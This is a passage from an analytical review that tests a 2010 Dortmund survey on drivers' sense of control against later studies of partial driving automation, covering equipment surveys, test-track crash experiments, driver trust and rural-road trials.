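Much of Weyer's later work continues the earlier work, including the claim that automation does not make people superfluous, but his position on opacity has shifted. In 2017 he stressed that complexity is partly in the operator's mind and that training can reduce this part. In 2022 he describes machine-learning systems as black boxes whose errors are often almost impossible to explain. In an example from Germany's federal office for information security, an image-recognition system mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign after a small alteration that most people would spot at once. Driver training cannot prevent such errors, and Weyer cites a proposal to build expert knowledge into the machine to filter out obvious nonsense. The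 step in the loss-of-control thesis from complexity to opacity therefore looks stronger in his 2022 paper than in his 2017 report.

Parts of the paper are out of date. Weyer doubted whether anyone would ever use technology in safety-critical settings while it was still learning, and wrote that reliable image recognition in traffic was a long way off. Waymo has since built a large driverless taxi service in American cities. Weyer did expect large safety benefits, and imagined 30 road deaths a year in Germany instead of about 3,000, but he gave no calculation for the figure.

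He also points out that people will no longer be able to intervene in a fully autonomous car, so they cannot lend control to the machine and take it back, as the pilots described. Weyer's definition of trust does not fit pedestrians because, unlike passengers, who have at least chosen to get in, they have made no choice. The Dortmund group had questioned only people at the controls.

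## Later evidence on what drivers feel and what they control

Few drivers in the 2010 survey had adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Carmakers have since combined the two functions into partial automation, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises it at all times. SAE International, an engineering body that grades driving automation from 0 to 5, classes this as Level 2.

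Supervising such a car is hard because, although it does most of the visible driving, it cannot handle everything and may give no warning when it reaches a limit. If it fails to detect an object in the lane, the driver has to notice without being prompted and act within seconds. The Dortmund group asked drivers whether they felt in control, but the answers cannot show whether someone who is mainly watching could still step in.

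### How the forecast for 2020 turned out

The 2010 respondents expected the machine to do much of the steering, braking and parking by 2020. *Marktdurchdringung von Fahrzeugsicherheitssystemen 2019* (Gruschwitz, Pirsig and colleagues, 2022) can be used to check this expectation. Gruschwitz, Pirsig and colleagues telephoned 5,049 households in 2019 and 2020 for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, asked each household about the equipment of one car, and weighted the answers to represent the country's cars. Gruschwitz, Hölscher and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey with 5,006 households in *Marktdurchdringung von Fahrzeugsicherheitssystemen 2021*.

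| Task | Machine share expected for 2020 | Relevant system | Cars with it, 2019 | Cars with it, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 28% | Lane-keeping system | 8% | 14% |
| Steering | 28% | Steering assistant | 3% | 6% |
| Braking | 41% | Adaptive cruise control | 11% | 17% |
| Parking | 51% | Parking assistant | 12% | 25% (probably 11%) |

The 2021 figure for parking assistants looks like an error. The same table lists rear-view cameras at 11 percent, down from 20 percent two years earlier, so the two entries were probably swapped.

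For the average car, the forecast was much too high. Even if every car with a lane-keeping system or a steering assistant had steered itself all the time, the machine's share of steering in 2019 would have been at most 11 percent. The same assumption gives 12 percent for parking. Braking is harder to judge because 80 percent of cars had a brake assistant, which helps in an emergency stop, and respondents may have counted that as machine braking.

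Equipment rates are only a rough measure of who does the driving, because owners may leave a system switched off or use it only on motorways. Respondents may also have pictured a new car when they thought of 2020. The average German car was 9.5 years old in 2019, so a typical car on the road in 2020 dated from about the time of the Dortmund survey. New cars changed faster, and FIA Region I estimates from used-car listings that more than 80 percent of new cars in Germany now have lane keeping. The respondents correctly predicted the direction of change but misjudged how quickly it would reach ordinary drivers.

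The comparison also casts doubt on the Dortmund sample. In 2010, 18.3 percent of respondents reported having adaptive cruise control, a higher share than among all German cars nine years later. Either the group recruited drivers with unusually well-equipped cars, so that the sample probably contained too many people who like technology, or some respondents confused adaptive with ordinary cruise control, so that fewer had the system than the survey suggests.

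The equipment survey also supports the suspicion that many of the 2010 parking assistants were simple warning devices. The Dortmund figure of nearly half is much closer to the 54 percent of German cars that had a basic parking aid in 2019 than to the 12 percent that had a parking assistant.

### Who drivers think is in charge

Drivers can be unsure who is controlling a car even when someone has just explained it to them. Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Who's in charge?*, studied 20 people who drove a modified Volvo through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area for about 90 minutes. The car had a partial automation mode, in which the driver remained responsible, and a mode that the researchers presented as Level 4. In the second mode, available only in dense traffic, the car appeared to do all the driving, locked the steering wheel and offered apps such as YouTube.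 A test driver was actually steering from the back seat with hidden controls. Participants learned this only afterwards, but the researchers had told them beforehand what each mode did and who was responsible.

In interviews after the drive, only two of the 20 participants correctly understood their responsibility in both modes. Most felt responsible all the time, so they were wrong mainly about the Level 4 mode, where ten mentioned that they were still sitting in the driver's seat. This mistake makes drivers too careful. Feeling too little responsibility is more dangerous, and there were signs of it in the partial automation mode. Some participants found the steering so good that they thought they did not need to intervene, and until a chime sounded, many overlooked the icon telling them to hold the wheel.

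The interviews also show that "control" can mean different things to drivers. With partial automation, many participants felt they were sharing control with the car, and some felt they were competing with it. In the Level 4 mode, some felt in control although they knew the car was driving, because they had switched the system on and could switch it off. A Dortmund respondent who reported feeling in control may have meant only that they could switch the system on and off.

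Novakazi and colleagues did not test whether automation lowers perceived control, so their findings don't contradict the 2010 result, but they make the Dortmund answers harder to interpret. They also fit the Dortmund group's own SimHybS experiments, in which participants misjudged how much of the job the assistance system had taken over. The Volvo study was small and covered a single first drive, however, so the confusion may fade with practice.

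### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

To measure actual control, researchers have to put drivers in a situation where they need it. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) created one on a test track near Gothenburg for *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Seventy-six people supervised a car that appeared to drive itself almost perfectly as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed either a rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car about 60 metres ahead. The participant's car did not brake or give a warning, and the participant had about three seconds to steer or brake.

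Twenty-one of the 76 participants hit the object. About a third of these 21 never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered. Yet all but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. The object had also come into view briefly about 11 seconds before the car reached it.

The researchers had also prepared the participants, 60 with classroom training and the other 16 with written instructions. The examples of what the car could not handle included objects in the lane. In an earlier analysis of the same experiments, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

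Everyone who crashed reported high trust that the automation would handle the situation:

| Trust in the automation | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 26 | 0 |

A gap this wide is very unlikely to be chance, but trust may not have caused it. Participants rated their trust after the event, and those who had just driven into a dummy car had a reason to say they had relied on their own car to brake. However, the timing of their reactions is consistent with the ratings. High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers.

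Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers may react too late because they expect the car to brake. Drivers normally react when an obstacle ahead grows in their field of view faster than they expect, so a driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more of this growth before acting.

Holding the wheel did not help drivers avoid a crash. Of the 30 drivers required to hold it, nine crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who were free to let go. A hands-on rule might still be useful in other emergencies, such as when a car drifts out of its lane.

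Drivers in the experiment were not asked how much control they felt they had, so it answers a different question from the 2010 survey. It does show that drivers can lose control in a way the loss-of-control thesis describes poorly. Unlike the crew at Warsaw, they could override the automation at any time, and the hazard was simply a rubbish bag in the road. Those who crashed could have avoided it, but most did not realise in time that they had to intervene. More than a quarter of the drivers lacked control when they had to take over, as in the last step of the thesis, but complexity was not the reason.

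### Why drivers switch systems off

Partial automation combines lane keeping with adaptive cruise control, and drivers trust lane keeping much less. FIA Region I surveyed 13,374 drivers through motoring clubs, mostly in Germany, Austria and Denmark. They rated their trust in lane keeping at 2.80 out of 5, almost a point lower than for adaptive cruise control. About 31 percent switched lane keeping off, compared with 13 percent for adaptive cruise control. The most common complaint about both systems was that they intervened unpleasantly.

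The survey bears directly on the Dortmund hypothesis because loss of control was the second most common reason for switching off adaptive cruise control, at 22.5 percent. It is unclear from the published results whether this is a share of all respondents or only of those who switch the system off. If it is only those who switch it off, the figure would amount to about 3 percent of drivers.

Either way, the result is compatible with the 2010 survey, which also found a majority who were generally content and a small group who felt much less in control. But it counts against any stronger claim that assistance systems do not make drivers feel less in control. Even in Denmark, where drivers were the most satisfied with both systems, loss of control was the leading reason for switching off adaptive cruise control, at 29.4 percent.

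Drivers also have less choice about lane keeping than in 2010. Since July 2024 every new car sold in the European Union has had to include it, so buyers who don't want it can only switch it off. Surveys of current owners should therefore capture more of the discontent that the Dortmund survey could have missed, although the FIA respondents were also unusually interested in technology.

### Assisted driving on rural roads

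Lane keeping got its worst ratings on country roads, and tests by Germany's insurance association, GDV (2025), help to explain why. Testers drove three electric cars with partial automation on a 232-kilometre circuit around Lake Constance, two thirds of it on rural roads. In about 24 hours of driving they recorded 262 "trigger events", or one every five and a half minutes, and 139 of them happened on rural roads.

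The GDV report describes these as events that required the driver to intervene, but its definition also covers situations in which the tester would merely have acted differently without the system. In 12 of the rural events, the car failed to recognise that a speed limit had ended, and the testers rated these at only 1.6 on a scale of danger from 0 to 10. More seriously, the car strayed in bends, 24 times towards oncoming traffic (average rating 5.4) and 24 times towards the edge of the road (4.7). Sometimes the lane-centring function switched itself off in a curve without alerting the driver.

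Rural roads made up 67 percent of the distance but produced only 53 percent of the events, so the count does not show that trouble was more frequent there than elsewhere. The insurers nevertheless say clearly that drivers should not generally use today's systems on rural roads. They consider the systems about as usable as on motorways only on rural roads built to a high standard.

They then staged three of these dangers on a test track with ordinary participants. Well over half made errors in handling them, although few had needed a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel. Some believed they had handed responsibility to the car and were surprised to have to step in.

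These tests do not measure perceived control, so they cannot refute the Dortmund finding, but they show how often a driver may need actual control. A driver who misunderstood a parking sensor in 2010 risked a dented bumper, while the same kind of misunderstanding with partial automation on a winding road could put the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

### Does it matter how drivers feel?

Later experiments on reaction times cannot show that Weyer, Fink and Adelt got the answer wrong, because their study tested whether drivers *experience* a loss of control. That experience also matters in practice. The FIA figures suggest that drivers switch off systems they dislike or distrust, and those systems then cannot prevent accidents. If fear of losing control had been widespread in 2010, carmakers and regulators would have needed to know. The survey gave them some reason to think that it was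 not.

A driver may feel in control because he or she trusts the car too much. The drivers who crashed at Gothenburg had spent half an hour in a car that made no mistakes. If a survey had asked them near the end of that time whether they had lost control, most would probably have said no, and their answers would have counted as evidence against the thesis. Similarly, the Dortmund respondents who had experienced malfunctions and felt less in control may have understood their cars more accurately.

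This objection has a weakness, because a driver who trusts the car completely may also feel less in charge of it. In the Volvo study, participants who thought the system had a great deal of control tended to feel less responsible. Feeling highly in control therefore does not prove that a driver overtrusts the car. To find out how the two are related, researchers would have to ask drivers how much control they feel during an automated drive and then confront the same people with an obstacle. Neither Novakazi and colleagues nor Pipkorn and colleagues did both.

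Weyer would expect experience and training to bring drivers' feeling of control closer to the control they actually have. The evidence is mixed. A survey by DeGuzman and Donmez, which FIA Region I summarises, found that owners of adaptive cruise control or lane keeping did not understand the systems' limits better than non-owners. But owners who used adaptive cruise control more often had less trust in it, which may be a sign of learning.

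In *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's partial automation and found that correctly understanding what the system could do did not guarantee that people used it properly. The driver quoted in the title was aware of this over-trust and admitted to using the system "too liberally". The researchers recruited mainly through social media groups, so enthusiasts are probably over-represented, but enthusiasts are also the drivers with the most experience.

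Knowledge and practice therefore seem to be weaker remedies for drivers than for pilots. Weyer's other remedy, human-centred design, has more support. The GDV report recommends that cars monitor drivers' eye and head movements as well as their hands, and that they provide only moderate steering assistance so that the driver always has something to do. This is close to the Dortmund group's idea of driving as a joint activity.

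The 2015 paper has had little visible part in this debate. Neither the Volvo study nor the insurers' report cites it, although both deal with drivers' understanding of their role. At least one later text on vehicle ergonomics cites it, but for the general point that researchers do not yet fully understand how drivers and automation cooperate in modern cars. That text's abstract does not mention the finding on perceived control.
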